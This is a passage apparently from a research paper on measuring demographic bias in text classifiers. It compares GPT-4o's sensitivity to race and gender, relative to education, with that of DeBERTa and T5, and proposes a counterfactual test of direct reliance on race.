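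In the CV dataset, race and gender can affect an applicant's quality only through education and what follows from it. A classifier that responds less to education should therefore also have lower scores for race and gender. GPT-4o's score for gender is 31% of its score for education, compared with 33% for DeBERTa and 35% for T5. For race, the figures are 61%, 55% and 65%. Relative to education, GPT-4o is about as sensitive to race and gender as the classifiers that Toker and colleagues trained on these texts. These scores therefore don't show that GPT-4o's developers reduced its direct reliance on demographic words, though they may well have done so.

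Mediators could also explain GPT-4o's high score for race on the violence dataset. GPT-4o responds strongly to a nurse's department, which race and gender influence in the causal graph but age does not. Its scores for race and gender are also well above its score for age. It might respond only to the department, or to both department and race. The dataset's rules make this easy to test. We could change the nurse's race without recalculating the department or anything else, and have GPT-4o write the interview again. If we also checked the new interviews for unrelated changes, the difference in output would be a reference for direct reliance.
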